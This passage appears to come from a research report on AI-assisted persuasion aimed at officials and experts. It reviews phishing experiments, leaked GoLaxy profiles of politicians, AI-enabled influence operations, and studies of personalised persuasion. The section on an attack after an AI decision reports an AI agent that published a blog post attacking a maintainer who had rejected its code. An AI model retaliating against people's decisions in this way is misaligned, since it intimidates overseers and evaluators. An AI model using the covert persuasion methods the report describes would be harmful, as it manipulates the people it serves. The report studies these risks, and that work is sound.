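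A language model may be a better filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 353 of the 363 phishing emails that Heiding and colleagues gave it, including all 301 written by AI. It flagged none of the legitimate emails, but there were only 18. Claude often cited the sender's address and other details about the sender as reasons for suspicion, which could help against a forged identity. Such a filter would have much less evidence to use if a letter arguing about a bill came from a genuine address and had no link or attempt to steal a password.

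The closest anyone has come to trying this on officials is a 2023 study by Julian Hazell, which Czybik and colleagues describe. Hazell had a model write phishing emails to more than 600 members of the UK Parliament, using facts from Wikipedia, for a few cents per email. Hazell never sent them, so the study shows only how cheaply someone could write to a whole legislature.

### Files on politicians

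GoLaxy, a Chinese company, may have gone further with the first two stages than any of these researchers. It is based in Beijing and sells software for monitoring public opinion. A research institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it in 2010. In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official at Vanderbilt University, a link to a collection of GoLaxy's internal documents (399 pages, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*). An employee unhappy about pay and working conditions appears to have leaked them.

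Goldstein studied the documents with Brett Benson, a political scientist at Vanderbilt who speaks Mandarin. They described the contents in a New York Times essay, which The Salt Lake Tribune also ran as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act*. The system in the documents closely matches the stages above. It collects a person's social media posts, builds a psychological profile, writes messages to suit that person's values and weaknesses, and has an invented persona carry on the conversation. Goldstein and Benson acknowledged that the documents contain no examples of these conversations.

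GoLaxy claimed to have profiles of 117 members of Congress, but accounts of who they were differ. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) describes them as sitting lawmakers, and The Record describes them as Republicans. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), whose reporter reviewed the documents, gives the most careful account. It describes the 117 as current and former members and reports that every representative named in the documents is a Republican, though the Times thought GoLaxy had probably collected information on Democrats too. The company also claimed to track more than 2,000 other American political and public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters, as well as journalists, scholars and entrepreneurs.

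No public evidence shows that GoLaxy sent any of these Americans a message. The documents do not show how detailed the American profiles are or what the company meant to do with them. Former US officials told the Times that the government had seen no sign of GoLaxy running influence operations in the United States. A file on a legislator could be little more than a list of the legislator's public positions on China, and many embassies and lobbying firms presumably keep similar lists.

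GoLaxy seems to have put more work into Taiwan. Doublethink Lab analysed the documents and counted 170 detailed files on Taiwanese politicians and about 23 million household registration records, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). Before Taiwan's 2024 election, the company recommended messages that would exploit divisions among voters. The Times could not tell from the documents whether GoLaxy had used its system to write and spread propaganda automatically there, or whether its campaigns had worked.

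GoLaxy denied almost all of it. The company told the Times that it had built no bot network or psychological profiling tool, had done no work related to Hong Kong or to elections, and had not specially collected data on US officials. But after the Times contacted it, the company began removing references to its national security work from its website. Part of the denial may still be true, because internal documents often describe what a company hopes to sell. Most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so many predate the better language models.

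Outsiders could not check the story when it broke in August 2025, and Axios noted in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* that it had been unable to verify the documents. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) released nearly 400 pages on 8 September in an archive called *The GoLaxy Documents*. Later readers were more cautious than Goldstein and Benson, who had called AI-driven propaganda "operational, sophisticated and already reshaping" public opinion. Ohlberg (2026) reports in *Outsourcing Influence* that the fake accounts in GoLaxy's files were at an early stage of development. She found that most AI propaganda systems in China still depend on human operators, and that fully autonomous ones still seemed to be mostly in testing. She also thinks GoLaxy is typical of a large industry that helps Chinese officials watch and steer opinion at home, so other firms may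 have similar files.

Reporting on GoLaxy has entered an American policy argument, though nobody has shown that the company's AI persuasion itself did. Barnes, who wrote the Times report, later described a letter in which two Democratic members of the House cited the report to protest against staff cuts at the intelligence office that monitors foreign threats to elections. Their concern was reasonable, given that a foreign company claimed to have files on their colleagues.

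### Campaigns about AI policy

Two other operations with links to China did send messages about AI policy, but to the public. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned. The people behind the first group probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. In a campaign OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", they posed as Americans and posted comments and cartoons on X blaming data centres for higher electricity bills.

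OpenAI named the second "Tech and Tariffs". These operators asked for comments and cartoons that attacked US tariffs as a bid for technological dominance, and specified that the cartoons should show President Trump and never Xi Jinping. It also linked them to X accounts that falsely claimed someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. ChatGPT had not written those posts.

Hardly anyone noticed either campaign. OpenAI put "Tech and Tariffs" in the lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to rate how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Category One means the activity stayed on one platform and did not spread. OpenAI did not assign the data centre campaign a category, but found no evidence that it spread meaningfully.

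The people behind the data centre campaign also came closer to targeted persuasion. They asked ChatGPT for messages urging a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer living in America, to speak about failures of US policy. The messages were to read as if they came from Chinese immigrants in America. OpenAI thought the tactic was new. The operators were trying to get a real person with an audience to make their case, and a sponsor would write to an expert for the same reason. OpenAI did not mention any response.

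OpenAI has a stake in this debate because it needs data centres, was itself a target, and presents AI infrastructure as a foundation of American technological leadership. Only OpenAI can see what the banned accounts typed, so others have to take much of its attribution on trust. The fake accounts linked to genuine news reports about electricity prices, and OpenAI accepted that they were exploiting concerns Americans already had. An official who remembered only the headline might dismiss local opponents of a data centre as dupes of China, which is the kind of reaction that worries people who hold the underreaction view. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing how little the campaigns achieved, since a more alarming account would have served its interests better.

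### Borrowed names

Some operators have tried to make up for their lack of reputation by using other people's. The International Burke Institute presents itself as a community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) identified it as the core of a covert Russian operation. The institute's website claimed famous thinkers such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia over Western countries. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles that the site linked to experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong name. One, on migration, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

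Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* adds that the site listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank where Brandt works, and that none of them had heard of the institute. Meta, which removed related accounts from Facebook and Instagram, found that the operators had also tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic websites. The copied articles were separate from these, and most were real research by other people.

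AI played a smaller part than some accounts suggest. According to OpenAI, the operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts promoting the website, and its models wrote neither the articles nor the country reports. The introduction to Brandt's article says ChatGPT helped build the institute, including its papers and index, but much of the supposed scholarship was copied, and some of the rest looked like machine translation from a Slavic language.

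The institute rejects this account. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post, it described itself as a publisher of original research with an open library of other scholars' work, "with full source attribution", which is hard to reconcile with the misattributed articles. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

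OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three, which means it used several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences. Most posts got few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. View counts may be a poor measure for a fake institute, because it would only have to mislead a few people who write briefings. An adviser who found its index, with a respected name attached, in a search might cite it without seeing the posts. Nobody has reported a case of this, and the institute's subject was national sovereignty, not AI. But the same method would work for an invented institute that claimed to test AI models.

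Impersonating a powerful person is a more direct way to borrow a reputation. In the summer of 2025, somebody posing as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal, using AI to imitate Rubio's voice and writing style. The State Department warned its diplomats in a cable that July. The impostor was probably after information or access to accounts, and officials described the attempts as unsuccessful and not very sophisticated. Still, the case shows that such messages can reach very senior people, at least when they seem to come from somebody the recipients would expect to hear from. The impostor relied on information about Rubio, and there is no sign that they tailored the messages to the recipients' opinions.

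### An attack on someone who made a decision about AI

In February 2026 an AI agent, a program that can act online without a person approving each step, published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software matplotlib. Shambaugh had rejected code that the agent submitted, because the project wanted a human to be responsible for such contributions, and the rejection stood after the post appeared. By Shambaugh's account, the agent had searched through past contributions to the project for evidence of hypocrisy, and it attributed the rejection to prejudice against AI. It is uncertain how far the person running the agent had directed this.

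The post was closer to intimidation than to persuasion, since it threatened a reputation and gave little reason to think the rule was wrong. Producing it still involved most of the stages, from gathering a person's public record to publishing an argument built on it. An evaluator deciding whether a model is safe to release also has a public record, and might hesitate to make a decision that could provoke a similar attack.

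No message in these cases changed an expert's view of what AI can do. The table lists the information each operator used about the intended reader or, where it mattered instead, about the apparent sender.

| Case | Target | Use of personal information | Topic | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment by Heiding and colleagues | 101 people recruited through universities | A profile of each person who received an AI email | Mostly research and career interests | 54–56% clicked on AI emails, 12% on ordinary spam |
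| Experiment by Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 university employees | Profiles of those with public information | Conferences, training and collaboration | 10% clicked on AI-personalised emails, about 4% on generic ones |
| Hazell's emails | More than 600 members of the UK Parliament | Facts from Wikipedia | Phishing | None, because Hazell never sent them |
| GoLaxy's American profiles | 117 current and former members of Congress and over 2,000 other figures | Profiles of unknown detail | Unknown | No known messages to them |
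| "Data Center Bandwagon" | American public | None reported for the data centre posts | Electricity costs of AI | No meaningful spread |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | Public in several countries | None reported for the policy posts | US tariffs and technology policy | Category One, with little or no engagement |
| International Burke Institute | Public and readers of policy research | Names and work of real experts, to lend authority | National sovereignty, Russia and the West | Low Category Three, with no known effect on policy |
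| False Marco Rubio | Five senior politicians | Imitation of Rubio's voice and style | Probably access to information or accounts | Unsuccessful, according to officials |
| Agent's blog post | One software maintainer | Record of past contributions | A project's rule on AI-written code | The rejection stood |

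## Does fitting a message to its reader make it more persuasive?

On average, personalisation makes generated text slightly more persuasive. In the largest test it added less than half a percentage point, much less than instructing the model to use facts in its arguments did. But that test and most others relied on a short survey for details such as the participant's age, party and opinion on the issue. An adviser's published articles would give a model far more information, and none of these experiments shows how persuasive it could be with them.

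Unlike the phishing studies, these experiments measure whether people changed their views, which is the third of the six steps. They provide little evidence about whether a message would arrive or get read, because participants had agreed to take part, usually for pay.

### How the experiments work

In most of the experiments, participants first rate how far they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of them, chosen at random, then read a persuasive message or talk with a model that argues for the statement, while a control group does something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, a difference between the groups' final ratings that is too large to be luck must come from the message or conversation.

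Testing personalisation requires a third group, which gets a generic message from the same model. Suppose the average final rating is 50 in the control group, 58 in the generic group and 58.5 in the personalised group. The personalised message moved people by 8.5 points, but personalisation accounts for only half a point of that.

### The largest test

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, under average conditions, moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side.

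The researchers tried three ways of personalising. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's initial rating and a few sentences from the participant explaining it. They also trained models on earlier conversations paired with this information and nine other facts, such as age, gender and party. Finally, they had a second model use all this information to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person. Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points, and the data are compatible with anything from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

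Other changes to the models did much more:

| Change | Added persuasion (percentage points) | Accuracy of the model's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the original training | 1.59 | Higher in larger models, if their later training was the same |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 in place of GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.50 | 12.5 points fewer claims accurate |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.32 | 2.2 points fewer claims accurate |
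| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 | For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims accurate, against 78% with other instructions |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | – |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their later training, in which a developer adjusts how an already trained model answers. The researchers estimated that this difference affected persuasion more than a hundredfold increase in computing power would have. Sponsors might not need one of the best models. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, moved people about 6 points by itself and about 9 when a second model picked its replies. With the second model, it was at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

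The adviser in the example received a letter, so the figures for single messages are also relevant. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from it, which implies that the message alone moved people about 7 points. So even without personalisation, a short text from a 2024 model could noticeably shift the public's opinions, at least for a few minutes.

### The 81 percent figure

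The best-known evidence for personalisation is a debating experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. Participants debated either another person or GPT-4, and some of their opponents received personal facts about them, which Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are* lists as gender, age, education, employment, ethnicity and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human debater in 64.4 percent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Gizmodo misreported this as GPT-4 being 64.4 percent more persuasive.

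People have misunderstood the study's other main number more seriously. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports that personalised GPT-4 raised the odds of a participant agreeing more after the debate by 81.2 percent. The comparison was with debates between two humans, as PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* explains, so the figure combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the personal facts. Some later work credits all of it to personalisation. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, at one point describe it as an increase in the probability of persuasion with personalisation, and they used the figure to decide how many participants to recruit.

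An 81.2 percent rise in odds is a smaller change than an 81.2 percent rise in probability. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a participant had a 30 percent chance of agreeing more after debating a human, the odds were 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. Raising them by 81.2 percent gives 0.78, or a probability of 0.78 / 1.78, which is about 44 percent. An 81.2 percent rise in probability would have given 54 percent. The estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval that runs from a 26 percent to a 161 percent rise in odds, so the 30 percent chance could have become anything from 35 to 53 percent.

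It is hard to tell how much of this came from the personal facts. According to PsyPost, GPT-4 did not significantly outperform human debaters when it lacked the facts, and human debaters who had them gained little. That suggests GPT-4 made good use of the facts. But two effects may be similar even when only one is statistically significant, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) lists only 300 participants for this study's comparison of personalised GPT-4 with humans. The result is some evidence that personalisation helps, but it is much too imprecise to overturn a result from tens of thousands of people.

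Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. It provides little evidence on personalisation, because only one of its 12 estimates, from Salvi and colleagues, involved it. Most of the models tested were already old when the literature search ended in May 2025.

### Smaller tests of personalisation

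*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison closer to the case of a letter. In two experiments with 3,681 Americans, GPT-4 argued against participants' views on immigration or schools. Some participants read a generic message, some read one fitted to their demographic and political characteristics, and some had a six-turn conversation. Most versions moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points. The researchers had predicted that the personalised message would beat the generic one, but it did not clearly do so. The experiments could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points, so this result is compatible with the 0.43-point gain in the UK experiments.

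Personalisation had mixed results in an election experiment published in Nature in December 2025. In the Polish part of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had models argue for one of two presidential candidates, and some of the models did not personalise their arguments. Personalisation made no significant difference to which candidate participants said they would vote for. Among supporters of one candidate, Rafał Trzaskowski, personalised conversations in his favour raised the stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points, and this gain disappeared without personalisation. But it also disappeared when the model argued in less specific terms, and supporters of his opponent showed no gain. With so many comparisons, one positive result for personalisation could easily be luck.

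A sender can also guess wrong about the reader. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, showed Americans short posts that asked for donations to cancer charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some suited the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some suited roughly the opposite person, so an older, religious, conservative man might get a post meant for a young, secular, left-wing woman. Participants could donate any part of a ten-cent bonus.

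In the first of two experiments, with 658 people, correctly personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones, and wrongly personalised posts raised less. In the second, with 642, participants gave an average of 13.7 percent of their bonus to each correctly personalised post and about 11 percent to each generic or wrongly personalised one. The donation results are inconsistent, and the sums were tiny. The ratings were more consistent, since participants in both experiments found wrongly personalised AI posts less persuasive than generic ones. This was not true of posts by human writers, perhaps because the model relied more heavily on the profile, which made its mistakes more obvious.

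If correct personalisation makes a message only slightly more persuasive, a small share of mistakes can cancel the gain. Suppose, for illustration, that a correct profile raises persuasion by half a point and a wrong one lowers it by five points. Personalisation would then reduce persuasion overall if more than one profile in 11 were wrong. The phishing tool that Heiding and colleagues tested described the wrong person in 4 percent of cases, which would still leave a small gain. An expert who finds their own argument misrepresented might react more strongly than someone who receives a charity appeal for the wrong age group.

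Dalmiere and colleagues gave 835 Americans texts on ten political issues, all personalised by AI. GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did. The experiment had no generic version of the persuasive texts, so it can't isolate the effect of personalisation, but it shows that personalisation doesn't guarantee persuasion. A small model did better after the researchers trained it on persuasive arguments, which fits the UK finding that later training matters more than personal facts.

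Models can also persuade well without any personal facts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared four models with a real campaign advertisement about immigration. Conversations with the models, which knew nothing about the participants in advance, raised support for the policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the advertisement. The comparison somewhat favoured the models because the conversations lasted longer than the 30-to-60-second video.

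### Why the results differ

The most obvious explanation is that most of the data, such as a person's age and party, was a poor guide to why they held an opinion. Two conservatives of the same age might oppose a minimum wage for different reasons, and an argument that answers one of them may be irrelevant to the other.

In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupils. Participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 53 percent of the conversations in which it received these measurements, and in 26 percent of the others. But along with the measurements, the chatbot received instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, which it did not receive in the other conversations. These instructions might explain part of the difference. With only 24 participants,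 the result is at most a reason to run a larger study. A stranger writing to an adviser would also not have these measurements.

The difference between conversations and single messages probably matters too. In a conversation, a model that starts with no personal information can learn what people think from what they say and respond to it. An experiment that gives the model personal facts at the start therefore measures only the advantage of knowing them a few minutes earlier. The writer of a first letter can't learn this way, so personal information could be more useful there. Argyle and colleagues tested single messages and found no clear gain, but they had little data.

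The benefit of tailoring also depends on how good the generic message is. If a model already uses the arguments that convince most people, the reader's age will rarely help it find a better one. Argyle and colleagues found that their generic and personalised messages made largely the same arguments and differed mainly in presentation. Tailoring may help more with an expert who works on AI policy, because they have probably heard the standard arguments and have answers to them. A persuader then has to know which answers are weak, and an article the expert has published often shows this.

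Some studies measure whether people think a message is persuasive, and others measure whether they change their minds or act. These results can differ. In the second donation experiment, participants rated the personalised AI posts no higher than the generic ones, even though personalised posts as a whole raised more money. According to Caffier and colleagues, several earlier studies that favoured personalisation relied on ratings.

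### Persuasion and accuracy

The UK experiments suggest that models persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44 percent of the differences in persuasiveness between the versions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. On that estimate, two extra claims were associated with a larger gain than personalisation.

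But the more persuasive versions were less accurate. Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would raise the effect from 9.4 to 15.9 points. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the effect would be 26.5 points. The number of claims per conversation would rise from about 6 to 22, and the share of inaccurate claims from 16 to 30 percent.

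False claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason people are persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But after controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers also found no evidence that inaccurate claims persuaded better than accurate ones.

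In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of a speaker's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the speaker had lied. Models beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and had eight hours of paid preparation. The models' advantage depended on how much they wrote. A model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its message length and typing speed to those of a human, it made about 12 and only tied with the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then.

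Telling models to argue with facts had worked in the UK, but Chen and colleagues got mixed results when they gave newer models the same instruction. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's persuasive effect slightly, from 17 to 20 points, but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, but those in which the model urged the participant to do something, such as call a representative, were much more persuasive. The researchers did not randomise these tactics, and a model may well have called for action when somebody already seemed convinced. Even so, using more facts probably does not make AI more persuasive in every case.

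Unlike these participants, an adviser has time to check claims. A letter from a stranger with 37 claims would probably go unread, and one false claim could discredit the sender. So a sponsor writing to experts has reason to make fewer claims, keep them true and mislead by omission. Knowledge of the subject seems to offer limited protection. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the models' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed participants and 5.4 among better informed ones. But these participants were members of the public, and even the better informed were seldom specialists.

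### Lasting effects and ordinary use

Most of these figures come from ratings participants gave minutes after the message. In the UK experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* followed participants for longer and found that an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 after five to ten months. Such decay would protect an adviser who reads a letter in January and advises on a bill in October, but a sponsor can send the letter the week before the briefing note is due, when decay offers much less protection.

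People also behave differently when nobody has asked them to discuss politics. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation with a model that openly tried to persuade them.

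The eight-week secret campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions vary, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the secret campaign would have shifted about 1 percent of votes, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted 21 percent. In 40 percent of cases, the secretly persuasive chatbot had no opportunity to mention the subject. Even among participants who did encounter its arguments, the estimated effect was only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation, perhaps because brief remarks in a conversation about something else aren't very persuasive.

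This is good evidence that a company could not easily steer the public through everyday chats, but it is weaker evidence about officials. Only 1.8 percent of the conversations on the platform concerned economic problems, whereas policymakers in the Penta Group survey mostly used AI for background research on policies and issues. A chatbot designed to influence them would have far more opportunities. Velez and colleagues also changed only the chatbot's instructions, and they kept those restrained to avoid suspicion. A company could train a model to be more persuasive, though users might then be more likely to notice. Users found even the restrained version slightly more biased than the ordinary chatbot.

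The letter to the adviser falls between these cases because it makes a sustained argument on one subject, as the open conversation did, but nobody pays the adviser to read it.

### Published arguments and beliefs about AI

None of these experiments gave a model the target's published work. The nearest equivalent is the few sentences that participants in the UK wrote to explain their initial opinions. Those sentences contained reasons, so the small gain in that experiment is some evidence against the targeting view. But survey participants may never have thought much about their opinions before explaining them. An article contains the author's considered reasons, the evidence for them and often the author's remaining doubts. Publishing it also commits the author to a position, which might make a change of mind harder.

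Argyle and colleagues caution that some hard-to-obtain background information might work better than what they used. A person's real reasons for an opinion might be one example, and experts often publish theirs. A direct test would compare letters based on an expert's own articles with equally good generic letters. It could also include letters based on someone else's articles, to measure how much a wrong guess makes a letter less persuasive.

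Evidence on beliefs about AI is just as scarce. Dalmiere and colleagues included whether AI benefits society among the ten issues in their experiment, but they averaged each participant's answers over all ten. Wei and colleagues offered AI ethics as a topic but did not report its results separately either. Universal basic income is somewhat related to AI because people in the industry have promoted it as a response to job losses, but an opinion about it is not a belief about what AI can do.

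Generated text can also change beliefs about facts, which are more like claims about AI capabilities than most of these political issues are. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, slightly more than the open conversation in their own study moved opinion on basic income. In those trials the model was usually arguing for the truth, against beliefs with little evidence. It is less clear whether a model could move a well-informed person as far towards a false belief about AI, because that person can look up test results or try the system in dispute.

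## Do experts and officials respond as the public does?

Officials change their positions when a source they trust gives them relevant information, and in 2020 they answered letters written by a language model almost as often as letters written by students. AI experts with settled opinions barely changed their views in two long debates about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, although experts who were newer to the question seem to have been more open. None of these studies used a language model to try to change what an expert or official believed about AI. They tested single steps in persuasion, such as getting a reply or changing a position, mostly with messages that people wrote.

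### Reasons to expect a difference

An adviser who knows how companies test AI models can notice that an impressive score comes from only 40 questions, or that the questions were online before the company trained the model. Most of the public would miss both. But people can also use their knowledge to defend what they already believe. The same adviser can find a flaw in every study they dislike, and can think of reasons why a weak study they like might still be right. If advisers do this, expertise would protect them well against a letter that contradicts their opinion but poorly against one that pushes them further the way they already lean.

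Expertise is also narrow. Someone who trains language models may know little about hacking or the labour market. Legislators vote on so many subjects that they are laypeople on most of them.

Officials have staff who read their mail and may screen out a stranger's letter. But those staff also write briefing notes and suggest witnesses for hearings, and usually nobody screens their mail, so a sponsor may do better by writing to them instead.

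### Letters from students and from GPT-3

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether US state legislators would answer letters written by a language model. They describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote letters taking a left-wing or right-wing position on one of six issues, such as gun control, policing or taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's best model, on the students' letters and had it write more. They sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to roughly 7,200 legislators.

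Legislators replied to messages written by GPT-3 about two percentage points less often than to messages written by students. The reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health care. GPT-3's rate was about four points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, and higher on education, though the education difference could be due to chance.

Kreps and Kriner treat a reply as a sign that the letter was credible, because a busy office would not answer something obviously robotic. That is reasonable, but some offices may answer almost anyone who appears to be a constituent. In terms of the six steps, a reply shows only that the message arrived and somebody dealt with it. The legislator may never have seen it, and an office can reply politely to a letter that changed nobody's mind. GPT-3 had to pass for an ordinary constituent, which is much easier than persuading a policy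 adviser to rewrite a briefing note.

The model is also long out of date. One of its letters introduced its writer as Rebecca Johnson, "a single father raising a daughter", which made at least one legislator suspicious. Kreps and Kriner advised staff to look for such slips and for letters that mentioned nothing specific about the district. Current models rarely make mistakes like that, and the software in the phishing experiments could have looked up the district. A repeat of the experiment with a model from late 2026 might therefore find no gap between letters written by people and by models. But legislative staff now know that models write letters, and they may be warier of all their mail.

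### Emails about AI policy

The closest test on AI policy used human-written messages. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with a leading AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Some offices received a story, such as Robert Williams's wrongful arrest because of facial recognition software, or growing competition between the United States and China. Others received expert information with a fact sheet. A control group received only a short description of the think tank and a link to its website.

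The researchers measured engagement by counting how many offices clicked on links to further material and how many registered for or attended a webinar about AI for legislators. Compared with the control email, stories raised engagement by 34 percent and expert information raised it by 28 percent. These are relative increases, so if a hypothetical 100 of every 1,000 control offices had engaged, 134 would have engaged with a story and 128 with expert information. The researchers concluded that stories and expert information worked equally well. Stressing ethics rather than economic competition also made no difference.

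The experiment measured whether legislators paid attention, which is where sceptics think most generated text will fail. It didn't measure whether any legislator changed their mind, although Schiff and Schiff describe narratives in an article about it as "at least as persuasive as expert information". One might have expected legislators to prefer facts on a technical subject, so after this result, a sponsor with no technical knowledge may be better placed than it seems. A true story can also mislead, because one wrongful arrest proves that facial recognition can fail badly but doesn't show how often it fails.

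Offices in more professional legislatures, which have more staff and longer sessions, were more likely to engage, as were offices in states with less experience of AI policy. Staff may therefore help outside information get in as well as keep it out. The legislators keenest to learn about AI may also be the least able to tell whether what they learn is accurate. However, the sender was a real think tank with a reputation, and an invented one might have had fewer clicks.

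### Briefings that changed votes

Policy information can change what legislators do, at least when it comes from somebody inside the legislature. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) reports an experiment in an unnamed US state. Zelizer, an intern for the Veterans Caucus, an informal bipartisan group of legislators, offered individual briefings to 76 legislators. For each legislator, Zelizer picked four bills at random from a list of 16. The briefing explained what problem each bill addressed, how it would change the law and what it would cost.

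| Outcome | Without a briefing on the bill | With a briefing on the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Cosponsored a bill (all 16 bills) | 8.1% | 13.5% |
| Cosponsored the one flawed bill | 78% | About 62% |
| Voted for the flawed bill | 93% | About 76% |

The briefings raised the rate of cosponsorship (publicly adding one's name to a bill) by 5.4 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 1 to 10 points. The effect of a favourable briefing was probably somewhat larger, because the average includes the flawed bill, which its briefing criticised.

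That bill contained a drafting error serious enough that powerful lobbyists opposed the bill. The sponsor corrected the error after the briefings and before the vote, but legislators who had heard about it were still less likely to support the bill. Only about 19 legislators had a briefing on the bill, so the figures are rough. They do suggest that a criticism can keep influencing people after it stops being true. This matters for AI policy because a test result about a model can be out of date within months.

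Briefings also affected legislators who did not attend them but shared an office with a colleague who did. Zelizer repeated the experiment the following year and, using data from both years, found that this indirect effect was nearly 80 percent as large as the effect of attending a briefing. It appeared only for bills that reached the floor, perhaps because legislators ask a colleague's opinion when they are about to vote. This is some of the best evidence for the targeting view's claim that one persuaded person will persuade others.

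The adviser's letter would be less likely to persuade than the caucus's briefings were. Legislators already trusted the caucus, and all 76 agreed to a meeting. They also had few other sources of information on veterans' bills, since the legislature had no committee for veterans' affairs and none of its 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, whereas AI policy has lobbyists on several sides. Zelizer's *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), the journal version of the first experiment, also reports that the briefings mostly convinced legislators who were already inclined to support a bill and did not persuade the others of its merits.

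Everything in the briefings was accurate, because Zelizer thought it would be unethical to mislead legislators about policy. Most researchers would presumably agree, so it is hard to test whether false or one-sided information would have worked as well. It might have, since legislators who trusted the caucus had little reason to check what it told them.

### How policymakers weigh new evidence

Officials seem to want evidence. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran an experiment measuring how much Brazilian local policymakers would pay to learn research findings, and found that the policymakers valued them. This does not show that officials interpret evidence well.

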